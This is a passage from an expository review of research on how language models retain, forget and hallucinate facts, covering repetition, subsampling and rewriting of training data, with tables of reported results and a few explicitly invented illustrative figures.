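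A model may still retain a fact that it can no longer recall. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), recall of old facts collapsed while a model was learning new ones, recovered as training continued on the same new facts, and then declined more slowly. The old facts did not appear in the fine-tuning data, so the model must have kept them through the collapse. With a different choice of answers for the new facts, recall declined steadily instead. Zucchet and colleagues also saw occasional recoveries, so some of the knowledge that seemed erased in their experiments may only have been temporarily inaccessible.

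The wording of new facts greatly affects how well a model retains old ones. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned one fact and then ten others in sequence, either from a single repeated statement or from varied examples.

| Original fact learned from | Recall after ten facts learned from repeated statements | Recall after ten facts learned from varied examples |
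|---|---|---|
| A repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The wording of the original fact hardly mattered. The experiment suggests that repeating a text verbatim can damage recall of facts that the text does not mention. But the model learned the facts one at a time, whereas pretraining mixes copies with much other text, which may reduce the damage.

### How quickly a model loses a fact

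In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured forgetting under more realistic conditions. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted 120 passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. In one condition, the model trained on the same passage ten times, 100 training steps apart. In another it trained on ten paraphrases, and in a third on the passage just once. They then continued ordinary pretraining.

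After each exposure, the probability of the correct completion rose within a few steps and then gradually fell. A model learns a fact this way only if the gains build up faster than they fade. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but models that had already trained on more text did not gain more.

To describe the forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated R, the share of the total gain in log probability that remained t steps after the peak that followed the last exposure. It fell according to

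R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log(t₂/t₁)

where a larger value of a means faster forgetting. Every doubling of the time since the peak costs the same share of the gain, so the loss is fastest at first. Because the gain is measured in log probability, the probability itself falls as a power law.

The table gives *a* for the 7-billion-parameter model at three stages of pretraining. The first number in each cell is for identical passages and the second for paraphrases.

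| Test | After 170 billion tokens | After 500 billion | After 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence from the passage | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.18 |
| Completing a reworded sentence | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| Combining several sentences | 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.19 |

The model forgot identical passages faster than paraphrased ones in seven of the nine comparisons. The other two were both at the last stage, where there was no difference for reworded sentences, and the model forgot paraphrased passages faster when it had to combine several sentences. Identical passages also produced larger gains at first on all three tests, but by step 2,000, when measurement ended, the two gains were about the same.

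Chang and colleagues argue that deduplication improves models partly because models forget varied text more slowly. Their data support this only weakly, because the paraphrases had caught up with the copies but not clearly overtaken them. The data better support a second advantage of paraphrases, which is that they push a model less toward reciting the text than exact copies do. After identical passages, the model was better at completing the original sentence than a reworded one, but after paraphrases this gap almost disappeared.

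These results are much less favourable to varied wording than Allen-Zhu and Li's. The difference may come from earlier training. Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained only on biographies, while the OLMo models had already seen at least 170 billion tokens of ordinary text, which probably has a similar effect to the celebrity biographies. Chang and colleagues also gave the model only ten exposures and tested it on completing sentences, not answering questions. The case for rewriting over copying would be stronger if a model with ordinary pretraining saw copied and rewritten facts equally often and could answer more questions about the rewritten ones long after the last exposure.

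### The longest useful gap between exposures

Chang and colleagues extended the forgetting curve to the point where R reaches zero to estimate how long the whole gain takes to disappear. They call this interval the learnability threshold. If a fact recurs at longer intervals, the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. The learnability threshold resembles the threshold frequency in capacity theory, but it results from forgetting between exposures instead of competition for space. Its exact length is uncertain because it comes from extrapolation, and related facts in the corpus could lengthen or shorten it.

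The interval also depended on the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes in each training step. When Chang and colleagues reduced the batch size from 2,048 to 128, each exposure had a larger immediate effect, but the model forgot faster, and the estimated interval in tokens became dozens of times shorter. A larger batch should therefore let a model learn rarer facts. Gu and colleagues, however, found that batch size made little difference to which biographies their models learned. This may be partly because they used the same batch size throughout each run, whereas Chang and colleagues changed it partway through training.

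Tests of a finished model can be misleading about forgetting. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes inserting single copies of documents at known points in the training of an OLMo 2 model. At the end of training, documents inserted early were about as detectable as those inserted over much of the rest of the run, which would suggest that the model had forgotten nothing over 45 billion tokens.

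Measurements during training showed that most of the effect of each document had in fact faded. The effects of later documents had less time to fade, but they were also weaker at first because the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the model's parameters) falls during training, and these two differences cancelled out. This experiment measured the effects of documents, not answers to questions about facts, but the same cancellation could affect any comparison of early and late exposures that tests only the final model.

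### What invented biographies leave out

Invented biographies are much simpler than web text. Nearly every sentence states one fact clearly, no source contradicts another, and most of the facts are independent, so a model can seldom infer one from the others. In real text, by contrast, a person's name may suggest a nationality. Allen-Zhu and Li, like Zucchet and colleagues, also trained small models, with well under a billion parameters, and most of their experiments included no other text that could take up the models' capacity.

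In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used more realistic material. They had GPT-4o invent events, write a structured fact sheet for each one, and turn the sheets into news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then continued training existing models, including Llama 3.1, on data that was 5% invented text and 95% ordinary web text. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions.

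Training on the varied documents improved accuracy the most and training on the fact sheets the least, although the model had memorised most of the fact sheets. There were only 100 fact sheets, so the model saw each one far more often than each document in the larger sets. The smaller gain fits the other evidence against exact repetition, but the fact sheets also differed from the documents in style, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of style.

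Accuracy also rose on questions about events that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had left out of training entirely, almost as much as on questions about events the model had seen. The model may have learned what GPT-4o's invented answers tend to look like, or the events may have overlapped more than intended. Either way, much of the improvement did not require the model to store the fact being tested. Random birthdays are less realistic, but they test recall more cleanly because the model can't guess them this way.

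## Trials that repeat chosen training examples

The experiments with invented facts fixed how often each fact occurred from the start. Miao and Kearns instead repeated a small part of a training set to see whether the model would make fewer false statements. In their best result, the hallucination rate fell by about 40%, but in another model, the same kind of repetition raised the rate when it came late in training. Prompted accuracy did not improve in the best result, so the model probably made fewer errors by producing a narrower range of statements, rather than by learning more facts.

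### Film facts in a bigram model

Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which generate each item in a text based only on the item before it. Training one means counting how often each item follows each other item, so researchers can train thousands of them and check everything they generate.

Each fact came from the film database IMDb and lists an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. To control the monofact rate, Miao and Kearns gave every fact a random number of copies and drew 10,000 training statements from the pool. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of more than x copies is 1/x^γ. With γ = 1, one fact in ten has more than ten copies, while with γ = 4, only one in 10,000 does. A low γ produces few monofacts because a small number of very common facts take up most of the draws.

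Each model generated 10,000 statements, and any statement missing from the full list of true facts counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate rose almost linearly, from about 0% at a monofact rate of 0% to about 50% at a monofact rate of 100%. These rates are compatible with Kalai and Vempala's lower bound only if the models with the most monofacts had a miscalibration of at least about 0.43, and miscalibration did rise with the monofact rate.

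The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of monofacts, because γ also changes how concentrated the sample is. When a few films dominate, the model has fewer chances to mix up different films. Miao and Kearns also tried Gaussian distributions, which make most facts about equally common. With these, the monofact rate stayed between 70% and 90%, and its correlation with hallucination was much weaker, perhaps partly because the range was narrow.

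The same contrast appeared in a test that put more than 1,000 invented statements into a prompt for Google's Gemini instead of training a model on them. Hallucination rose with the monofact rate under Pareto distributions but showed no relationship to it under Gaussian ones.

### Adding copies to a trained model

Selective upweighting of a bigram model takes four steps.

1. Train the model by counting the pairs of neighbouring items in the training set.
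2. Choose k of the training statements.
3. Add one to the count of every pair that occurs in them, and one to the count of each statement's first item.
4. Convert the counts back into probabilities.

The result is the same as training on a set with one extra copy of each chosen statement. Miao and Kearns calculate the monofact rate from the original set, so the extra copies don't change it.

Each training set in this test had 5,000 statements. Upweighting the first 312 of them, about 6%, sharply increased miscalibration, and hallucination fell. The reduction was greatest in sets with many monofacts, where it reached about 50%. As the number of upweighted statements approached 5,000, miscalibration and hallucination both returned to their original levels, because duplicating every statement doubles all the counts and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

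This exact return to baseline results from counting and does not occur in neural networks. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* describes fine-tuning OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on the same examples for one, three or five epochs. Calibration error was about the same at every monofact rate after one epoch, but increased with the monofact rate after three or five. Repeating the whole set can therefore miscalibrate a neural network even though the relative frequencies of the examples stay the same.

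### Fewer errors from the same knowledge

Miao and Kearns explain the reduction by saying that the model shifts probability onto facts it has learned well, which leaves less probability for false combinations.

- Timothée Chalamet, Zendaya, *Dune: Part Two*, Denis Villeneuve, Adventure, 2024
- Amy Adams, Jeremy Renner, *Arrival*, Denis Villeneuve, Mystery, 2016

After "Denis Villeneuve", a bigram model has no information about which film came before, so it continues with each genre half of the time. Half of its statements are therefore false, such as that *Dune: Part Two* is a mystery from 2016. With extra copies of the first statement, the model more often starts with Chalamet and more often continues with "Adventure", so fewer of its statements mix up the two films.

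The table shows how accuracy changes with the number of copies. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives the right genre when prompted with the first four items.

| Copies of *Dune: Part Two* | Copies of *Arrival* | False statements | Accuracy for *Dune: Part Two* | Accuracy for *Arrival* | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 44% | 67% | 33% | 50% |
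| 11 | 1 | 15% | 92% | 8% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With eleven copies of the first statement, the hallucination rate falls by more than two thirds, while average accuracy stays the same because the gain for one film equals the loss for the other. True statements about *Arrival* drop from 25% of the output to 0.7%. Someone who measured only the hallucination rate and average accuracy would see a large improvement and no drawback.

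Miao and Kearns next tested T5 and GPT-2, neural networks that can use the whole preceding text, so they can tell the two films apart and do not face this tradeoff. But Miao and Kearns's best trial showed the same combination of fewer hallucinations and unchanged accuracy.

### A smaller replication

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, reran the bigram experiment with invented statements that each name a person, a food and a place. Their 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places allow 25,000 statements, of which they designated 2,000 as true. They trained the model on 200 statements, added ten copies of each one chosen for repetition, and had the model generate 3,000 statements. Hallucination decreased only modestly and did not fall steadily as they repeated more statements.

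Some unevenness is expected because the benefit must disappear once every statement has the same number of extra copies. The small effect is more surprising, because ten copies are a stronger treatment than the single copy in the film experiment.

The design may be partly responsible. Each food occurs in eight of the 200 statements on average, so the model has many opportunities to pair it with the wrong place. There are also only 11.5 false statements for every true one, far too few for Kalai and Vempala's formula to guarantee any hallucination. The replication supports the direction of the effect in bigram models but gives no reason to expect reductions of 40% or 50% in general.

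Ramesh and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the counts, as some privacy methods do. This also miscalibrates the model, but hallucination rose as they added more noise. Noise can give probability to pairs of items that never occurred together in training, whereas upweighting only strengthens pairs from true statements.

Miscalibration therefore reduces hallucination only if it moves probability toward true statements, but the lower bound subtracts miscalibration in either direction. In the film experiment, the models with the most monofacts were the most miscalibrated before any upweighting, and they hallucinated the most. Miao and Kearns conclude that the direction of the model's errors matters as well as their size.

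The same problem affects a version of the bound that they derived for practical use. Miscalibration depends on the true distribution, which developers do not know, so they replaced it with a quantity that requires only the training set and the model:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − √(D/2) − allowances for sampling and for the number of falsehoods

To calculate D, they sort statements into groups by the probability the model gives them. They then compare two distributions: the share of training statements in each group and the model's total probability for that group. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much distributions differ. In the film experiment, D tracked miscalibration closely.

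With 200 groups and 99% confidence, the sampling allowances are about 0.15 for 10,000 statements and 0.015 for a million, so the formula is useful mainly for large training sets. D is never negative, whichever way the model errs, so a developer who sees it rise after a change to the data cannot tell from D alone whether hallucination has become more or less common.

### Fine-tuning on biographies

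Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned two language models from 2019, Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2, on 10,000 biographies in ordinary prose. They again used Pareto distributions to set the monofact rate and measured both free generation and prompted accuracy. Lower monofact rates led to fewer hallucinations and shortened the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues had described.

The upweighting trials repeated a chosen 5% of the training examples ten times each, so these 500 biographies made up more than a third of the training text.

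Upweighting significantly reduced hallucination in six of eight configurations (p < 0.01), and the size of the effect varied with the monofact rate. The largest reduction, about 40%, occurred in T5-Small (60 million parameters) at a monofact rate of 27.65%.

The treated model's prompted accuracy stayed at about the level it had reached before the repetition began. An untreated model kept improving with ordinary training and eventually overtook it, although the untreated model's hallucination rate remained high. Miao and Kearns describe the reduction in hallucination as coming without a loss of accuracy, which is correct when the treated model is compared with itself before the treatment. But a developer would have to choose between the finished treated model, which makes fewer false statements in free generation, and the finished untreated model, which completes more prompts correctly. The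 untreated model could well be the better choice for a system that mainly answers questions.

If the repetition had helped the model store many more facts, its prompted accuracy should have risen. Flat accuracy could mean that the model improved on the repeated biographies and got worse on the others, as in the two-film example, or that little changed for either group. Separate accuracy figures for the 500 repeated biographies and the rest would show which happened.

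### Early and late repetition in GPT-2

In GPT-2, by contrast, repeating examples late in training raised the hallucination rate, and repeating them early lowered it by only 8–10%. Repeating them at both stages gave no benefit.

These weaker results are probably more relevant to current models, nearly all of which simply continue a text, as GPT-2 does. T5 instead has one component that processes the input and another that writes the output. But the two models also differ in size and earlier training, so the difference in design may not have caused the weaker results.

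Early repetition may have worked in GPT-2 for a reason unrelated to miscalibration. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, training first on a subset of the people helped a model get past the plateau sooner, and repeating some biographies early could have a similar effect. Late repetition would come after the plateau, too late to help in this way, but it could still displace other facts. That would explain why combining early and late repetition brought no gain, but this is a guess that Miao and Kearns did not test.

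Repeating chosen examples can help or harm depending on when a developer does it, which makes the method hard to use. The trials provide no rule for finding the right moment in a new model, so a developer would have to test several, which takes little compute for T5-Small but a great deal for a large model.

### The examples that they repeated

Miao and Kearns chose the examples at random, so they did not test whether repeating monofacts in particular would help a model store them. At a monofact rate of 27.65%, a random choice of 500 examples would include about 138 monofacts. The treatment therefore mostly repeated facts about people who already appeared more than once in the training data.

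Repeating only monofacts could work differently. According to capacity theory, extra copies of a fact help if they raise its frequency above the threshold. Ten exposures may still be too few, since Kassner and colleagues' small model recalled almost none of the facts that occurred fewer than 15 times.

A trial could separate these effects by repeating the same amount of text in three versions of the training set. One would have extra copies of monofacts, one of common facts and one of random examples. The first version would leave half of the monofacts unrepeated for comparison. Higher prompted recall of the repeated half would show that the model had stored more facts, and lower recall of the other half would show how much the repetition had reduced learning of the unrepeated monofacts.

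However, exact copies may not be the best way to add exposures. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, extending training on a single repeated statement to 192 steps kept recall high, even for reworded questions, but did not consistently improve the model's ability to apply the fact or combine it with others. Training on varied examples gave better results on questions that tested those abilities.

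The usual check for too much repetition is prediction loss on the target domain. It would probably not reveal such problems, because a model can predict that kind of text well on average and still give wrong dates and names. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that models could train on the same fine-tuning data up to 64 times before they began to overfit by this measure, so ten copies would look harmless.

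### Measuring how many facts a model can produce

There is some evidence that heavy repetition makes a model's output less varied. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), models that had memorised their training examples too thoroughly produced text that was much less varied, in both wording and meaning, than that of normally fine-tuned models. The tasks involved reasoning, so the result only suggests what might happen with facts.

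Repetition can also lead a model to produce fewer correct statements that are absent from its training data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* tests this by training models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. A monofact here is a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurs in only one training example. The test materials entered a public database after the cutoff date of the models' training data.

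After one epoch, models trained on more monofacts correctly predicted more of the new materials. This held when all the training sets contained 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 sets of elements, so greater variety does not explain it. On unseen materials from the same database version as the training data, models trained on more monofacts made both more correct predictions and more hallucinations.

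After three or five epochs, additional monofacts no longer led to more correct predictions. Repeated training did better than a single epoch when there were few monofacts, but worse when there were many. Chemical formulas follow rules, so an unseen formula is much easier to guess than an unseen birthday. For facts that a model can partly infer, moving probability onto statements it has already seen may therefore remove correct guesses along with false ones.

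The simplest way to measure this narrowing is to count the distinct true statements in a sample of fixed size. The count misses statements that a model could produce but did not happen to produce in that sample. The Good–Turing method can estimate those as well, if researchers apply it to the model's output instead of its training data. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives the formula

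coverage = 1 − f₁/n

where n is the number of outputs and f₁ is the number of meanings that occur exactly once among them. Coverage is the estimated probability that the next output will repeat a meaning already in the sample. Dividing the number of distinct meanings in the sample by the coverage gives an estimate of how many the model could produce in total. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses the same idea to estimate how much a model knows beyond what appears in its sampled outputs.

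The following invented figures show how a 40% reduction in hallucination could hide a loss of knowledge. The formula here covers only true statements, because it would otherwise count false ones as variety.

| | Before repetition | After repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Statements generated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False statements | 400 | 240 |
| True statements | 600 | 760 |
| Distinct true statements | 450 | 300 |
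| True statements that occur once | 330 | 152 |
| Coverage | 45% | 80% |
| Estimated total of distinct true statements | 1,000 | 375 |

If the estimated total had risen to 1,500 instead, the same reduction in hallucination would suggest that the model had learned more. However, the estimate tends to be too low when some statements are much more common than others, and upweighting makes output more uneven in this way. Where researchers have a complete list of the facts, as they do for invented biographies, they can avoid this problem by prompting the model for each one.

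### Larger models and ordinary pretraining

Frontier models are thousands of times larger than T5-Small and may fail on rare facts for a different reason. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), they store facts from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages almost as often as facts from popular ones, but have more trouble recalling the facts from rarely viewed pages. The difference in storage is far greater in Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model.

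Repeating such facts would then help a large model only if it made them easier to recall. Recall also depends on how the model learned a fact, so rewording the fact might help more than copying it. These results may not apply to true monofacts, which appear only once in the training data, because other websites often copy or restate even obscure Wikipedia pages.

Repetition also has a larger downside in pretraining. In fine-tuning, the repeated biographies competed only with other biographies. Showing 5% of a pretraining corpus ten times would make training 45% longer or, if the length of training were fixed, require dropping almost half of the other text. Reflection AI repeated its better web pages at most about twice.

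Fine-tuning on facts can damage a model's other abilities. *InstructReplay* (2026) trained three models that could already follow instructions on 9,600 question–answer pairs. Their scores on four benchmarks that require written answers fell by 35 points on average, while their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, changed by no more than three points.

The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. One of the fine-tuned models wrote a single sentence when asked for a letter to a friend. The experiment did not compare repeated with unrepeated data, so it doesn't show that upweighting would make this damage worse. However, a trial that tests only facts or uses only multiple-choice questions would not detect the damage.

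A trial should also check whether the model still knows what it learned in pretraining. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* takes facts that the model reliably knew beforehand, leaves them out of the fine-tuning data and tests the model on them afterwards.

Some harm from repetition may appear only in later training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) trained a small set of added parameters on repeated solutions to maths problems, and performance collapsed when those parameters were then trained on a new task. Training on fresh solutions instead avoided the collapse. If repeated facts have the same effect, a developer who repeats facts before teaching a model to follow instructions would need to measure hallucination again afterwards.

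## Trials that remove, subsample or rewrite facts

Repeating chosen examples takes training time away from all other text. A developer with a fixed budget can also give some facts more exposures by dropping other facts or by stating the same facts in fewer words. In some trials, models learned several times as many facts this way. A related approach rewords each text instead of repeating it verbatim. Most of these trials measure correct answers, and few test what a model outputs when asked about a dropped fact.

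### Why fewer facts can lead to more correct answers

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, studied models whose training data contain more information than the models can store. They show that such a model's accuracy is lower than its capacity would allow, and that the shortfall is greater when some facts are much more common than others.

An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a model has 5,000 bits of capacity for 1,000 equally common facts, and each fact has 1,024 possible answers, so storing it takes 10 bits. The model could store 500 facts completely and nothing about the others, which gives 500 correct answers. It could instead store 5 bits about every fact, narrowing each answer to 32 possibilities, but guessing among those gives only about 31 correct answers. The average prediction loss is 5 bits per fact either way, so minimising the loss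 does not favour storing complete facts. If the data contained only 500 facts, the model could store all of them completely.

When some facts appear much more often than others in the training data, the common ones keep recurring after the model has stored them, which wastes exposures. Rare facts may appear just often enough to take up some of the model's capacity, but not often enough for it to get them right.

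Ye and colleagues therefore select training data by its loss, to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies. According to the plain-language summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the method skips facts that take up space without being learnable and emphasizes rarer facts that the model can learn. It avoids counting the facts in the corpus, which would be slow and imprecise. However, a high loss can mean either that a fact is beyond the model's capacity or that the model hasn't seen it often enough yet, so a selection rule could drop facts that needed only a few more exposures.

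The method raised accuracy to the capacity limit on partly synthetic data with random facts. Ye and colleagues then trained GPT-2 Small, with 110 million parameters, from scratch on an annotated version of Wikipedia. The model learned 1.3 times as many facts about entities with selection as with standard training, and it matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset.

Something other than capacity, such as too few exposures, probably limited the larger model, so matching it is less impressive than it sounds. If the two models learned equally many facts, making the model about twelve times as large without selection also increased the number of facts by a factor of only 1.3, whereas storage grew in proportion to size in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. The factor of 1.3 is also a net gain, so the small model may have lost some facts it would have learned from the full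 dataset.

### Dropping biographies at random

Gu and colleagues tried a simpler method, dropping people at random. If biographies keep the same share of the training tokens, each remaining person appears more often. According to the knapsack argument, this can raise the facts about them above the threshold frequency.

Gu and colleagues tested dropping people from the training data in the setup from their mixing experiments, which used 410-million-parameter models and biographies of 1.28 million invented people. When biographies made up 30% of the tokens, accuracy on them was near zero, and average accuracy on five general tasks was already 2.09% lower than without biographies. The researchers considered a drop of more than 2% unacceptable. Dropping people raised accuracy on the biographies and kept the general tasks within this limit, but only if enough people were dropped.

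| Share of people kept | People kept | Frequency of each person, compared with keeping everyone | Accuracy | Accuracy for the people kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,280,000 | 1 | Near zero | Near zero |
| 62.5% | 800,000 | 1.6 times | Near zero | Near zero |
| 56.25% | 720,000 | 1.8 times | 39.81% | About 71% |
| 50% | 640,000 | 2 times | 37.46% | About 75% |
| 25% | 320,000 | 4 times | 23.53% | About 94% |

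The accuracies rise with the share of people kept and always stay below it, so they almost certainly cover all 1.28 million people, including the dropped ones. The last column depends on this assumption.

Keeping 56.25% of the people instead of 62.5% makes each one appear only 11% more often, but the model goes from knowing almost nothing to knowing the equivalent of all the facts about 510,000 people. Having the best result so close to this failure is a problem for a developer who does not know the threshold in advance. Keeping only 25% is safer and makes the model more reliable on the people it has seen, but reduces its total knowledge to the equivalent of all the facts about 300,000 people.

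Gu and colleagues also tested the method on Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 real people, each with ten paraphrases. They continued pretraining an existing model with 410 million parameters on a mix with 10% biographies. Dropping half of the people quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. When they instead doubled the biographies' share to 20%, the model became so much worse at predicting other text that they stopped training after 20 of the planned 32 billion tokens.

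Subsampling makes sense only when raising the share of biographies in the training data is impractical. Without subsampling, accuracy reached about 80% when biographies made up 40% of the data. A model trained on only 56.25% of the people can never get far above 56.25% accuracy. This limit would also apply to a larger model with enough capacity to learn every biography, so a subsample chosen for a small model is a poor training set for a large one.

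### Stating facts in fewer words

Shortening the text that states a fact can make the fact more frequent without dropping anyone from the training data. Gu and colleagues condensed each Wikipedia biography into a single line with the person's name, birth date and occupation, labeled N, B and O. They added these lines to the ordinary biographies and kept the two together at 10% of the training tokens.

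When the lines totaled a tenth of the length of the original biographies, the facts in them became about twice as frequent, and the model learned four times as many. At three tenths, the facts were about three times as frequent, and the model learned 20 times as many. The number of facts learned grew much faster than their frequency, which suggests that many had been just below the threshold. The increases were also large because the model had learned little from the ordinary biographies at this ratio.

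The gain is limited to the three details in the line. Because the total stays fixed, adding lines 30% as long as the biographies means the model sees the biographies' other details, such as a person's schools and prizes, about 23% less often.

The model in this trial trained on the facts in short, rigid lines as well as in an ordinary biography and its ten paraphrases. The varied text could link each fact to the name, while the short lines added exposures with little extra text. Rigid lines alone might have taught the facts poorly, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models could not answer questions about people whose facts appeared only in a single fixed text.

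### Rewriting instead of copying

Developers of large models now rewrite source text at scale. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes rewriting knowledge-rich text to train a model with about a trillion parameters. The team split long documents into segments, had a language model rewrite each segment in various styles and perspectives, joined the results, and checked that the meaning still matched the source.

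To find out whether this works better than repetition, they continued training an early version of the model in three ways and tested each resulting model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes through the text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

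The model saw each fact about ten times in every case. This is close to the comparison missing from the experiments with invented facts, because the model had already been through ordinary pretraining and had to answer questions. Rewriting scored 5.2 percentage points higher than copying, but a single rewritten version repeated ten times accounts for 3.6 of those points, so most of the gain did not come from variety. The rewriting model may have stated facts more clearly than Wikipedia does, or in a form closer to the questions. Using ten versions instead of one added only 1.6 points, and the published scores have no margins of error.

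Kimi Team rewrote each collection of text at most twice for the final model. The team lists factual accuracy, hallucination and toxicity among the unsolved problems of synthetic data. If a rewriting model gets a date wrong, it adds a false statement to the training data, and a check on overall meaning could easily miss the error.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) used a model to generate learning strategies for each document and then training text based on those strategies. Models with 8 billion parameters trained on this text correctly answered 66% of the questions in a subset of SimpleQA whose answers are in Wikipedia, compared with about 16% after ordinary fine-tuning on the documents themselves. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company documents, the scores were 26% and about 10%, respectively.

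These models learned from the same documents the questions came from, so the scores measure how well a model learns selected material rather than how much it knows in general. Lin and colleagues also trained a more general model on a trillion generated tokens, more than 100 times the length of English Wikipedia. It answered factual questions better than models with hundreds of billions of parameters, but generating that much text is expensive.

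*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a training corpus that the company PleIAs and several universities derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model writes 100 questions about each passage, varying the question type, difficulty, language and kind of person asking. Another answers them using the passage and a related one. The 10,000 most important articles contribute all their sections, while most of the others contribute only their introductions, so the developers decide in advance which facts get any exposure.

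They tested the resulting models by asking them about 500 entities from the SYNTH articles, then had another model compare each claim in the answers with Wikipedia. The last column of the table excludes claims that the article neither supported nor contradicted.

| Model | Training tokens | Claims supported | Claims contradicted | True share of claims that could be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
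| SYNTH model, 0.6 billion parameters | 158 billion | 42.1% | 11.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | About 36 trillion | 31.1% | 16.3% | 65.7% |
| SYNTH model, 13 billion parameters | 50 billion | 46.0% | 10.3% | 81.7% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion parameters | About 5.1 trillion | 33.1% | 7.0% | 82.6% |

The two larger models each use only about a billion parameters per token. The smaller SYNTH model made more true claims and fewer false ones than Qwen3-0.6B, although it was trained on less than a hundredth as many tokens. The larger SYNTH model made more true claims and more false ones than OLMoE, and its checkable claims were no more accurate than OLMoE's. All the questions were about subjects that SYNTH covers, which favours the SYNTH models.

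The developers also trained two otherwise identical models with 0.6 billion parameters, one on ordinary Wikipedia text for about 17 epochs and one on educational PDF documents. Even after some extra training on conversations and test questions, both scored 11 to 14 percentage points below the SYNTH model on open-ended tasks. But SYNTH also contains arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and written-out reasoning, and larger models generated all of it, so the difference can't be attributed to better learning of Wikipedia's facts alone.

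### When someone asks about a missing fact

Dropping a fact adds it to the missing mass, but the monofact rate does not reveal this if the remaining facts all recur.

In Gu and colleagues' experiment, dropping 560,000 people from the training data eliminated almost no correct answers, because the model trained on everyone had learned hardly anything about those people. Wrong answers about them could still become more harmful, because a model that learns about some people may also become confident in false answers about the rest, as Zucchet and colleagues' models did.

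The SYNTH models provide a more direct test because their developers know exactly which articles the training data cover. They asked the larger model about 600 entities that have good Wikipedia articles but are left out of SYNTH. *It's All Training* reports that the model declined to answer for 67% of these entities, compared with 20% of the entities that SYNTH covers. When it did answer, 62% of its checkable claims were true, compared with 82% for covered entities. OLMoE, which was trained on web text that probably covers many of the omitted entities, declined for only 7% of them and was right 81% of the time.

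If each answer contains one checkable claim, the SYNTH model would make about 20 true claims and 13 false ones for 100 missing entities, and OLMoE would make about 75 true and 18 false. Leaving these entities out of the training data thus removes nearly three quarters of the true claims but less than a third of the false ones.

The SYNTH model would probably have made many more false claims without training in how to decline. For a fifth of the questions in its corpus, the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The developers included these because a model that sees only questions with confident answers learns to answer everything. Ordinary web text contains few such examples, so a base model trained on a pruned web corpus should guess far more often. A developer who drops facts could use the list of dropped facts to write questions for the model to learn to decline. But the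 SYNTH model also declined to answer for a fifth of the entities it had studied, so such training can also suppress true answers.

### Rare facts in combination

If a fact is dropped from the training data, the model also lacks it for every question that combines it with other information. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) studied when a model can combine pieces of information that it has seen only once each.

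Zhou and colleagues' theory covers linear models, which add up the contributions of the features in each example. A few features are common and most are rare. If an example contains only one rare feature, the model can estimate the contribution of the common ones from other examples and attribute the remainder to the rare one, so it can learn a rare feature from a single example. They prove that the expected squared error on a test example that combines t such features is at most about σ²t, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training labels. With noise-free labels, the error approaches zero as the training set grows.

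A similar effect occurred in neural networks that add up the values of three images. Some of the images were characters that appeared exactly once in training. A network that processed each image separately could still add up the values in examples with two of these characters, if it had memorized the training data. Networks did much worse if they processed all three images together or were trained with settings that discouraged memorization.

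These results may not carry over directly to language models, which are far more complex and often fail to store a fact after one exposure. But they suggest that removing people from the training data can hurt performance on questions that combine facts about more than one person, which a test of single facts would miss. If a developer keeps a random 56.25% of people, the training data cover both people in a two-person question only 32% of the time. That is still an improvement if the model would otherwise have learned nothing, but it is a large loss for a model with enough capacity for everyone.

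### Changing the objective

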